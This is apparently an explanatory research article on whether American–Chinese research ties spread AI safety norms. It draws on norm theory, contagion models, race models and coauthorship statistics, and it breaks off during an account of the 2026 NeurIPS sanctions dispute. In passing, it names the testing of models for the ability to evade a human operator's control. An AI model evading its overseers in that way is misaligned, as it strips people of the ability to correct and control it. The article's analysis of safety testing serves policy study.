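# Do international research ties spread AI safety norms between rival states?

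## What does it mean for a research tie to spread a safety norm?

A research tie is any lasting link between researchers in two countries, formed by writing joint papers, training for years in each other's laboratories, or regularly meeting the same colleagues at conferences. American and Soviet physicists had such ties during the Cold War, and American and Chinese researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have them today. Policymakers and scholars disagree about what these ties spread. Some expect scientists who work together to pass on caution, such as the habit of testing a dangerous technology before releasing it. Others expect them to pass on know-how that a rival will then use.

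Fear of losing know-how drives a good deal of current American policy. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that its audits of major American universities had led to the end of more than 80 collaborations with Chinese "entities of concern". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the news in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026) and urged all institutions to cut their ties to the party. Six days earlier the committee had made its case in *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), released with more than 700 pages of records from National Science Foundation investigators. The records cover undisclosed foreign posts, pay from Chinese institutions and membership of Chinese talent programmes. They are good evidence of concealment, but they don't show whether know-how then reached the Chinese military.

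Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, makes the case for contact. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, wants the two countries to share ways of testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading a human operator's control. He grants that working out how to test for an ability can come close to working out how to build it. His answer is a matter of proportion: if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, cooperation could also give the United States a stronger hand in shaping norms for technologies like AI. (Not every defence of research ties is about safety. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China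 Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* rests largely on the point that China now leads in science, so that Americans who break off contact lose access to it.)

Both camps could be right about the same joint project. To tell, one has to be clear about what passed between the researchers.

### Norm, practice, technology, capability

A safety norm is a shared expectation, in a profession or among states, about what people must do to prevent serious harm. One example is the expectation that a developer will test a new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A safety practice is what a laboratory or company does, such as testing a particular model for those abilities.

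Safety technology is a device or method that reduces the risk of accident or misuse. One example is Inspect, software that the British government's AI Security Institute made for testing AI models. Capability is the ability to build or use a more powerful technology, whether or not it is safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in China, as an AI example. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved methods for training large neural networks.

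Any of these four can easily occur without the others. A laboratory can install Inspect without believing that anyone ought to test before release, and another can believe it but never find the staff to do it. Some methods also belong under two headings. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to make models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful. Bucknall and colleagues call this kind of by-product a capability externality.

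Three AI safety practices come up most often. The first is testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The second is publishing a safety framework, in which a company sets out in advance how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Companies began to publish these in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. The third is incident reporting, which means telling a regulator or other developers when something has gone wrong so that they can avoid the same failure.

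### From hearing of a test to proving that someone ran it

A safety norm can spread to another country at four levels: awareness, endorsement, adoption, and compliance that outsiders can check. For example, a lab may know about testing for dangerous abilities before release without endorsing it, endorse it without doing it, or do it without letting outsiders check.

Awareness means only that people on the other side know of the practice, as they do in China. Western essays on AI safety are freely accessible there and get coverage in major technology and finance outlets, as AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), laboratories there had also acknowledged the tests but had not systematically adopted them. This level needs no research tie, because anyone can read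 the essays.

Endorsement means publicly declaring that a practice should be followed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish how they would assess and reduce severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the first signatories, although the organisers had approached others. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic commitments that December that closely mirrored the Seoul text.

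A laboratory adopts a safety norm when it puts the norm into practice. In the summer of 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, written with the organisation Concordia AI, along with the results of risk tests. It used Inspect, a safety-testing tool, for the work. The norm, the practice and the technology all seem to have spread together, which is about as clear an instance of adoption as the AI record offers. The adoption is still partial. The institute tested a range of Chinese and foreign models, but testing other developers' models does not show that Chinese developers hold back their own until the tests are done.

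The highest level is compliance that outsiders can check, and few companies anywhere do well on it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the American government in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether a low score means that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it, so the paper recommends disclosures that others can verify.

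*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of international bodies along similar lines: building consensus on risks, setting norms, helping developers to implement them, and monitoring compliance through audits or licences. An organisation that is good at building consensus may be useless at monitoring compliance. The levels probably also differ in how much contact they require, since a fact can spread through one conversation, while people may need to see several examples of a burdensome habit before they copy it (sociologists call these simple and complex contagion).

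A signed joint statement proves only that its signatories endorse a norm. Such statements are the most visible product of meetings between scientists. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* notes that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western experts, led to several statements expressing strong concern about AI risks. But signing requires little of a scientist and does not bind the scientist's employer. The people who attend such meetings may also have held the view before they met anyone from the other country.

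Even companies that promise something specific often fail to carry it out. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six Seoul signatories that had published no safety framework. Three were Chinese (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) and three were not (Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute), so the problem is not limited to Chinese companies.

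An endorsement does have some value. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and separates the existence of a norm from the conduct it is supposed to explain. Its evidence for a norm is that people feel obliged to justify breaking it. For example, American officials explained at length why they needed land mines in South Korea, which they would not have had to do without a growing norm against mines. Similarly, a company that signed at Seoul and then released an untested model would owe its critics an explanation.

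### Why contact might change what states do

Two theories from the study of international relations give reasons to expect more than signatures.

Haas (1992) gave the theory of epistemic communities its standard form in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, tests for valid knowledge, and a policy project. In Haas's account, officials facing a problem they do not understand, often after a shock, turn to experts. The experts explain causes and effects, and their explanations influence what the officials take their country's interest to be. Some experts then obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats, and their view outlasts the crisis. Haas found this pattern in his study of the Mediterranean clean-up, where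 ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies for the work and staff them with like-minded ecologists.

Haas lists conferences, journals and research collaboration among the channels that turn a national community into a transnational one. A transnational community then gives governments on both sides of a border the same advice.

Haas's definition excludes whole professions. Economists in general are a profession, he writes, while a school such as the Keynesians could be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, AI researchers in general are a profession, and an American and a Chinese scientist who publish together on image recognition need not share any view of what could go wrong. People who work specifically on AI safety come closer to meeting the definition. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues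 found that these researchers had formed an epistemic community with close-knit networks and its own jargon, and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most research on the theory has looked narrowly at scientists and at single cases. A single case of experts getting their way cannot show how often experts with equally good ties failed. Haas concedes that leaders may consult experts merely to justify what they already want, and that the distribution of power between states still limits what expert networks achieve. One study in his collection, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found expert agreement possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl", which advanced AI is not.

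Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the spread of a norm. In the first, emergence, people with strong convictions about proper conduct ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade a few states. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, persuaded states to protect the wounded in war. The second stage, the cascade, begins when enough states have accepted the norm, rarely fewer than a third of them. Other governments then follow even without pressure at home, because they want to look legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. Votes for women, for example, took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, and then about 48 more adopted them in twenty years. In the last stage, internalisation, people follow the norm out of habit and stop arguing about it.

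Scientists could help spread a safety norm in two ways. Professional training teaches people what to value as well as how to do the job, so a student abroad may absorb both. Repeated joint work on technical tasks can also build trust that eventually becomes habitual. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that track II dialogues, meetings of experts who do not formally represent their governments, may build trust this way.

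Critics usually complain that the theory explains norm cascades only after they happen. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that scholars had no account of why a norm tips and no criteria for predicting where or when one would. The theory also fits AI awkwardly, because peer pressure requires many peers and two countries build most of the leading systems. Petrova shows that the norms against land mines and cluster munitions cascaded although the United States, Russia and China all opposed them. A norm about testing advanced AI would largely miss its purpose if it spread this way, without being adopted by the two countries that build most of the leading systems.

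### Working together, acting in parallel, and copying the wrong thing

Neither theory is very specific about what kind of contact is needed. Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently, and collaboration, in which they pursue a shared goal jointly. Ministers from 27 nations and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement of intent at Seoul. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they ran a joint testing exercise. People who run a test together learn more about how to test a model, and perhaps about how to build one, than people who agree on a text.

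Sheehan's proposal, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", is closer to coordination. Each government would act on risk because its own security requires it, and the two would also exchange some methods. He does not think either government can trust the other's assurances, but he expects each could tell from a serious conversation whether the other has thought hard about a danger.

If he is right about self-interest, similar conduct in two countries is weak evidence that anything spread between them, because each may have seen the same danger and chosen the same remedy on its own. A research tie has spread a safety norm only if people on the other side adopted the norm, at one of the four levels, and would have adopted it later or not at all without the tie.

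"The other side" may be the American one. China requires developers to register and test models and has rules for labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from these requirements while rejecting the censorship they also serve. Technology already moves from China to the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American developers make sustained use of Chinese open models, which anyone can download, and that scientists in the two countries take up open models in much the same way.

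Under either theory, the habit that spreads may be a bad one. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that no norm looks bad to the people who promote it. A researcher who believes that quick release serves science will teach that to a visiting student with as clear a conscience as a colleague who believes in months of testing. Visitors can also learn carelessness from hosts who have promised to be careful. The companies scored on their White House promises did worst on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A Chinese laboratory that copied what those companies visibly did would have learned to neglect security, or at best to say nothing about it.

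## Why might technical knowledge cross borders more easily than safety norms?

A Chinese engineer who reads how an American laboratory sped up its training runs can try the method the same week. Copying the laboratory's practice of testing its models for a month before release is harder, because the tests take time, colleagues will ask why they are necessary, and perhaps nobody else in the city runs them. Sociologists explain the difference by how many people someone needs to see doing a thing before copying it, while economists look at who bears the expense.

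### One contact or several

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) defines a simple contagion as one that spreads through contact with a single source, as a cold or a football score does. A complex contagion requires contact with two or more people who have already adopted the behaviour.

They give four reasons why people might wait for several others to adopt a behaviour before adopting it themselves. The behaviour may only be worthwhile once others have joined in, one person's word may not be enough to make it credible, or it may look improper until respected colleagues do it. The fourth reason, the excitement of crowds, matters less for software testing. Any of the first three could apply to a laboratory considering a costly test. For instance, a delay for testing hurts the laboratory less if its competitors delay too.

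Centola and Macy were arguing against the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who had claimed in 1973 that anything spreads further through acquaintances than through close friends. Acquaintances are often "long ties", which link people who have few or no other contacts in common. A ring of people, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, shows why his claim could fail. One long tie across the ring is enough to carry a rumour to the far side. But a behaviour that people adopt only after two of their contacts have needs three links between the same two neighbourhoods: two to convince the first person there, and a third so that this person and someone from the original side can together convince the next. In general, a behaviour that people adopt only after *a* of their contacts have needs a bridge of *a*(*a* + 1)/2 links, or six links when *a* is three. Links placed at random almost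 never form such a bridge.

They then simulated a grid of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each, and replaced more and more local links with random ones. This only made a simple contagion spread faster. A behaviour that required contact with two adopters stopped spreading once about a tenth of the links were random, and one that required three stopped at about 3 per cent. In every run, the behaviour reached either nearly everyone or less than 1 per cent of people.

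A researcher who sees one foreign colleague at a conference each year has a long, thin tie. A joint laboratory where several American and several Chinese researchers all know one another is a wide bridge. The distance across the Pacific is not itself the obstacle. *Complex contagions* (2022), a later overview, points out that wide bridges can also span long distances.

Famous scientists may not make up for a lack of wide bridges, meaning multiple ties between groups. In Centola and Macy's model, a few people had enough influence to convince all their neighbours single-handedly, but the behaviour still needed wide bridges to spread further. This was a rather severe test, because they lowered everyone else's influence to keep the average constant. They also suggest that a well-connected manager may hear of an innovation early but adopt it late, because many of the manager's contacts have not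 adopted it. A large laboratory with visitors from many countries could similarly hear of a safety norm early and adopt it late.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory has 10 outside contacts, and each has a 3 per cent chance of being a foreigner who has adopted some practice. Suppose also that one such contact is enough to pass on a fact, while a costly norm takes three. With *n* contacts and a chance *p* for each, the binomial formula gives the probability of at least *k* adopters:

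P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* contacts out of *n*. For the fact, the sum simplifies to 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent. For the norm, subtracting the chances of zero, one and two adopters gives 1 − 0.7374 − 0.2281 − 0.0317, or about 0.3 per cent.

If the share rises to 30 per cent, as in a joint laboratory, the chance of at least one adopter increases less than fourfold, to 97 per cent, while the chance of three or more increases more than two-hundredfold, to about 62 per cent.

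The formula assumes that each contact adopts independently of the others. In practice adopters cluster, because people form ties with those who resemble them (homophily) and because colleagues copy one another. If the average share of adopters stays at 3 per cent, but one laboratory in ten has a share of 30 per cent and the other nine have none, a laboratory picked at random has about a 6 per cent chance of having at least three adopters among its contacts, up from 0.3 per cent. Its chance of having any falls from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent. The same amount of contact therefore does more to spread a burdensome norm, and less to spread a fact, when a few laboratories have most of it.

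Assuming independence can also overstate the norm's prospects. A sceptic may count three adopters who all learned a practice from the same supervisor as one opinion. The formula also leaves out the seven contacts who haven't adopted the practice, though they may argue against it. Nobody can look up the true share of adopters for the United States and China, because coauthorship data count joint papers, not colleagues who have adopted a safety practice.

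### How well the theory has held up

In 2007 Centola and Macy knew of no study that had directly tested the need for wide bridges, and their main model assumed that nobody adopts below the threshold. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) simulated 1,000 people and relaxed that assumption by giving anyone with a single adopting neighbour a small chance of adopting. Once that chance passed about 0.7 per cent per round, random long ties sped up the complex contagion. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) varied the chances of adoption both below and above the threshold. Even under the most favourable conditions, tightly clustered networks beat random ones by a 5 per cent margin in only 22 per cent of the combinations. Clustering helped mainly when adoption was close to impossible below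 the threshold and close to certain above it.

An exceptional Chinese AI institute might adopt a safety practice because of a single foreign contact. It could then show the practice to its neighbours, who would no longer need foreign contacts of their own. But such cases are rare, and they have few chances to occur because only a handful of companies build the leading systems.

The threshold also depends on what people are asked to adopt. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025), 399 people decided whether to gamble for money on an urn of coloured balls, given how many of four other people had done so. When participants could see that 90 per cent of the balls were winners, those who gambled needed an average of only 0.3 others to go first. When half the balls were winners, the average was 1.83. Hiding the colour of half the balls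 in the better urn raised its average from 0.3 to 1.59. In simulated networks using these thresholds, long ties helped the attractive gambles spread but made almost no difference to the unattractive ones, which hardly spread at all.

Engineers can see the gain from a faster training method within days, while the benefit of a test for a rare catastrophe is much harder to observe. If this comparison is fair, the number of contacts needed for a norm to spread depends partly on incentives.

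### Who pays for the delay

A developer that adopts a new capability collects the benefit itself. A safety practice may mostly benefit strangers, while the developer alone bears the delay. The developer will adopt it if

avoided losses + outside pressure > cost of delay

Avoided losses are the fall in the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost to the developer. Outside pressure includes fines, lost customers and embarrassment in front of peers. Suppose a month of testing costs a company $50 million in delayed sales and cuts by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion. The avoided loss is $20 million, so the company skips the test unless outside pressure is worth more than $30 million. Without that pressure, it would skip the test even if the accident would cost the whole world $100 billion, which would make the test worth $1 billion to the world.

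Research ties can make a developer more or less willing to delay a model for safety testing. Foreign colleagues may persuade the developer that an accident is more likely than it had thought, or share software that shortens testing, and their disapproval puts pressure on it to test. But they may also accidentally reveal that their own next model is nearly ready, which gives the developer more to lose by waiting.

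Two innovations in nineteenth-century surgery spread at different speeds, although both helped patients and presumably spread through much the same contacts. Surgeons took up anaesthetics within months and aseptic surgery over decades, according to *The spread of medical innovations*. Joseph Lister's recommendations against infection took a generation to become routine, the surgeon Gawande writes in *Slow Ideas* (2013). *Why are we so terrible* (2013) quotes Gawande's explanation that pain was visible and immediate while germs were invisible and did their harm later, and that only anaesthesia made life better for doctors.

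AI developers sometimes say that their caution depends on their rivals' caution. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

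### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

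More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more information can too. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if everyone knows every team's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With *e* and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent when they also know each other's.

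Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, adapted the model to two states and let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. Between bitter enemies in a highly decisive race, open knowledge is again more dangerous than private knowledge. In less decisive races, open knowledge is safer because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans built fast. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' four.

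Research ties are one way for rivals to learn about each other's progress, so in these models the same visit could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth. Nobody in either model feels obliged to test anything, so the models show what happens to safety without norms, not that norms would fail.

How much the rivals fear a shared disaster also matters. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety is not part of that formula, so any precaution that slows progress counts as a loss, and both sides cut precautions to the minimum. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites other analysts who call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the technology, so mutual restraint is the rational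 choice for both sides.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when each picture holds for two firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. If the hazard is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leader that gets too far ahead of safety research pauses to let it catch up. At intermediate hazard levels, either can happen. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while. This argument for openness is absent from the one-shot models because nobody in them can respond to what a rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

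If this is right, facts could sometimes substitute for norms. Convincing evidence that a system is dangerous can cross a border through a single contact, and it might slow a rival that shares none of the sender's principles. But such evidence also hints at how advanced the sender's work is. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory whose warning prompts others to put defences in place but may also lead a competitor to speed up. In this model, warnings still reduce the expected risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower chance of that accident, because it would stay silent if it expected a warning to do more harm than good. That result can fail if laboratories are paid to issue warnings.

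*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the spread of a safety norm always depends on the number of contacts. In the experiment, pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had, and more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent was careful. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference. The findings about opponents come from an exploratory analysis done after the preregistered hypotheses failed, and the players were not running AI laboratories. Still, in a race between two developers, one side's adoption of a safety norm may be enough to lead the other to adopt it.

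### Safety practices that pay for themselves

Many real safety practices don't reduce performance, although Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that every gain in safety does. Testing a model for errors makes it a better product, and so does training it on human feedback. For practices like these, the gain in quality is added to the left side of the inequality, and a developer may adopt them without any pressure. They should then spread as any useful technique does, through published papers and casual acquaintances.

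This is a good reason to doubt that safety always spreads poorly, but it applies less to precautions against rare disasters. Customers notice when a model writes faulty code. They are unlikely to notice that it could help someone make a pathogen, so a developer can sell a reliable product without ever testing for that. Reporting accidents to competitors is even harder to justify commercially, since it helps them and embarrasses the company that reports. A developer that tests only to improve its product has also adopted the practice without accepting the norm, and may stop testing when it is no longer profitable.

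Technical knowledge does not always cross borders easily either. Anyone can download published code, but tacit knowledge, which people pick up mainly by working together, needs close ties just as safety norms do. Some weapons work depends on such knowledge. A joint laboratory that is good at passing on a demanding safety norm will probably also be good at passing on tacit knowledge.

### What the cases should show

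If the number of contacts matters, facts and published methods should spread abroad with little or no contact. Burdensome practices should spread mainly where people worked closely with several others who already followed them, as in a joint laboratory or an institute with a group of returnees (researchers who trained abroad and came home). If laboratories often adopted burdensome tests after their staff met one foreigner at a conference, that would count against the theory.

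If incentives matter more than research ties, laboratories should adopt a practice soon after an accident, a new law or a customer's demand, whether or not they have foreign colleagues. They should adopt practices that improve their products first. They should also keep a practice that benefits them after the tie that introduced it ends, but they may gradually abandon one that depends on foreign colleagues' approval when the visits stop.

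Close research ties should spread know-how along with norms, so burdensome norms should rarely have crossed a border without some technical capability crossing too. The most likely exceptions are precautions that people can explain without explaining how the dangerous technology works.

The race models imply that precautions should weaken when rivals are level and a small lead decides the winner, and weaken less when both sides fear the same disaster. If scientists in two rival states kept up a burdensome safety practice through a close race, with no law or customer requiring it, that would be good evidence that they were following a norm.

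## How closely do American and Chinese AI researchers work together, and what can the data prove?

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers in any other pair of countries. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) put the number of joint papers at more than 46,000 over the previous decade. Joint papers are the easiest research ties to count because authors list their institutions. But a list of authors doesn't show how closely they worked together, or whether any of them changed how they test their models.

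### How many papers they write together

Joint papers by American and Chinese researchers are a small minority at the top of the field. WIRED reported in January 2026 that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest of the three major machine-learning conferences, had authors in both countries. A year earlier, 134 of 4,497 did. The number of joint papers rose by 5 per cent, while their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. This fall is weak evidence of a real decline, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

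NeurIPS accepted only about a quarter of the 21,575 papers submitted that year, so WIRED's count covers a small and selective part of the field. Over the decade The National describes, joint AI papers averaged about 4,600 a year, more than thirty times the number WIRED counted at NeurIPS.

Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS and found that American and Chinese institutions accounted for a substantial part of the authorships, so the low share of joint papers is not due to a shortage of authors from either country. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), which draws on the same group's analysis, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had replaced Google as the top contributor. Researchers in the two countries mostly write separate papers for the same conference. Ren Mengye,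 a computer scientist at New York University who was the conference's communications chair in 2025, told The Wire China that he had seen "very few, if any" collaborations between them. One paper in every 37 was a collaboration, which is more than he suggested but few enough to explain his impression.

Research on AI safety has grown faster in China than in the United States. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown University project behind the 46,000 figure, counted AI safety articles published from 2019 to 2024:

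| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one author in the country | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Share of the world total | 21% | 12% |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |

The count includes only articles in English, so it misses any that Chinese researchers published in Chinese. Some of the growth could also come from authors who switched to English. An article with authors in both countries counts once for each country, so the totals don't show how many of China's 6,772 articles had an American coauthor.

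The Emerging Technology Observatory seems to define safety broadly. The ten companies with the most safety articles include Robert Bosch, a German engineering company best known for car parts, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many of these articles probably have little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A Chinese laboratory could contribute to the 365 per cent growth by publishing an article on making a driving system more reliable.

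Bucknall and colleagues looked at the coauthors of American safety researchers. China overtook Britain as their largest source of foreign coauthors in 2017 and kept that position in every later year with complete data, which means up to 2022. However, a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign coauthor at all. Papers with a Chinese coauthor are therefore the largest part of a fairly small minority. (The shares for individual countries also overlap, because a paper with both Chinese and British coauthors counts towards both.)

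These counts don't show how the researchers are connected to one another, which matters a great deal for the spread of norms. The 141 joint papers at NeurIPS could come from 141 separate pairs of acquaintances or from a dozen joint groups whose members all know one another. On Centola and Macy's theory, the dozen groups would be far better at spreading a burdensome practice. Counting by affiliation can also mislead. One person with a post in each country can produce a "joint" paper alone, while a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford and an American colleague there adds nothing to the total.

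Most joint papers may also come from researchers who don't work closely with the people who decide whether to release a model. Universities and public institutes are still the backbone of Chinese AI research, according to an index described in Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成* (2026), although influence is concentrated in leading companies and new laboratories. If a professor at Tsinghua learns a testing method from an American coauthor, someone still has to persuade a company to use it.

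### More joint papers, but fewer than expected

The number of joint American-Chinese papers can rise even as the relationship weakens, because both countries now publish far more than they used to. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to correct for this. They collected 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, plus about 1.2 million other papers that cited them, and recorded which countries' researchers wrote together and cited each other each year.

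Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because some countries collaborate far more than others. In 2021 French researchers wrote 52 AI papers with Tunisians and 198 with Italians. Yet France accounted for almost 15 per cent of Tunisia's 352 international collaborations that year and only about 5 per cent of Italy's 3,630.

To put every pair of countries on the same scale, Gallo and colleagues asked how many papers two countries would write together if they chose partners at random. They built a null model, an imaginary world in which each country keeps, on average, its real number of partner countries and its real number of joint papers, while everything else about who works with whom is random. Many sets of random networks would meet those two conditions. They chose the set with the maximum entropy, a measure of randomness, so as not to slip in any further assumption, for example that neighbours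 prefer to work together. Then they drew 500 random networks for each year and compared the real number of joint papers with the average:

z = (observed papers − expected papers) / standard deviation of the random networks

A positive *z* means two countries work together more than their general habits of collaboration would predict, and a negative *z* means they work together less. A link counted as significant if *z* averaged above 2 from 2017 to 2021.

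An invented example shows how *z* can fall while collaboration grows. Suppose the model predicts that researchers in two countries will write 1,000 papers together, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, and they write 900. Their *z* is −0.1. Some years later the model predicts 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 4,000, and they write 3,000. The number of joint papers has more than tripled, but *z* has dropped to −0.25.

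The standard deviations in this example are so large because, in the model, the number of papers between two linked countries follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is nearly as large as its average. For a pair that writes many papers, *z* is therefore close to the proportional shortfall. Even if the United States and China had stopped writing together completely, they would have scored only about −1. Gallo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for this wide spread, and the gap between the two countries became more significant. A second check, which kept each country's number of joint papers exactly fixed instead of fixed on average, also supported their main findings.

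The United States and China fit the invented pattern. They have published more joint AI papers than any other pair of countries since 2008, and the number kept rising. But the expected number was higher and rose faster, so the gap between the actual and expected numbers widened from 2000 to 2021. The same happened with citations. The China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that mainly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage, cannot have started this divergence, because it ran from 2018 to 2022, long after the divergence began.

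Gallo and colleagues may overstate their finding when they conclude that the two countries are "holding back" on collaboration. The expected number of joint U.S.-Chinese papers rises whenever either country writes more papers with anyone. If Chinese researchers start many projects with colleagues in Pakistan, that number rises and *z* for the United States and China falls, even though no American or Chinese researcher has turned down a partner. The model also doesn't account for distance or language. These barely change from year to year, so they can't easily explain why the gap widened, but new partners closer to home could.

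Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that the AI partnership between the United States and China peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. Gallo and colleagues found that joint papers increased up to 2021. The two studies used different databases, and Zhang's finding may concern the share of joint papers, which can fall while their number rises. Both studies describe two clusters of research, one around each country.

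Other countries connect the clusters. The United States had significant links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly neighbours or countries with strong historical ties. Gallo and colleagues analysed the 30 most productive countries and found that France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel were growing closer to both powers. Britain and Germany were growing closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan were growing closer to China and further from the United States. Australia and Spain are hard to place because they were moving towards both powers on one comparison and only towards China on another.

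A safety norm could therefore reach researchers in Beijing through colleagues in Paris or Tokyo without appearing in any count of American and Chinese coauthors. Safety software may spread without coauthorship. Shanghai AI Lab used Britain's Inspect software even though, by this measure, ties between British and Chinese researchers had been weakening for two decades.

The data include AI papers only through 2021, before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks. The network Gallo and colleagues describe therefore predates most of today's safety practices.

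### The NeurIPS dispute of 2026

Researchers from both countries also meet regularly at conferences, and in March 2026 a mistake about sanctions nearly shut many Chinese researchers out of the largest one, NeurIPS. A foundation in San Diego runs NeurIPS, so it has to obey American sanctions law. On 23 March, the conference announced in the handbook for its December meeting that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that included dozens of Chinese organisations. According to The Wire China, the companies affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that researchers were unsure whether the rule also stopped people at these institutions from editing or reviewing papers.

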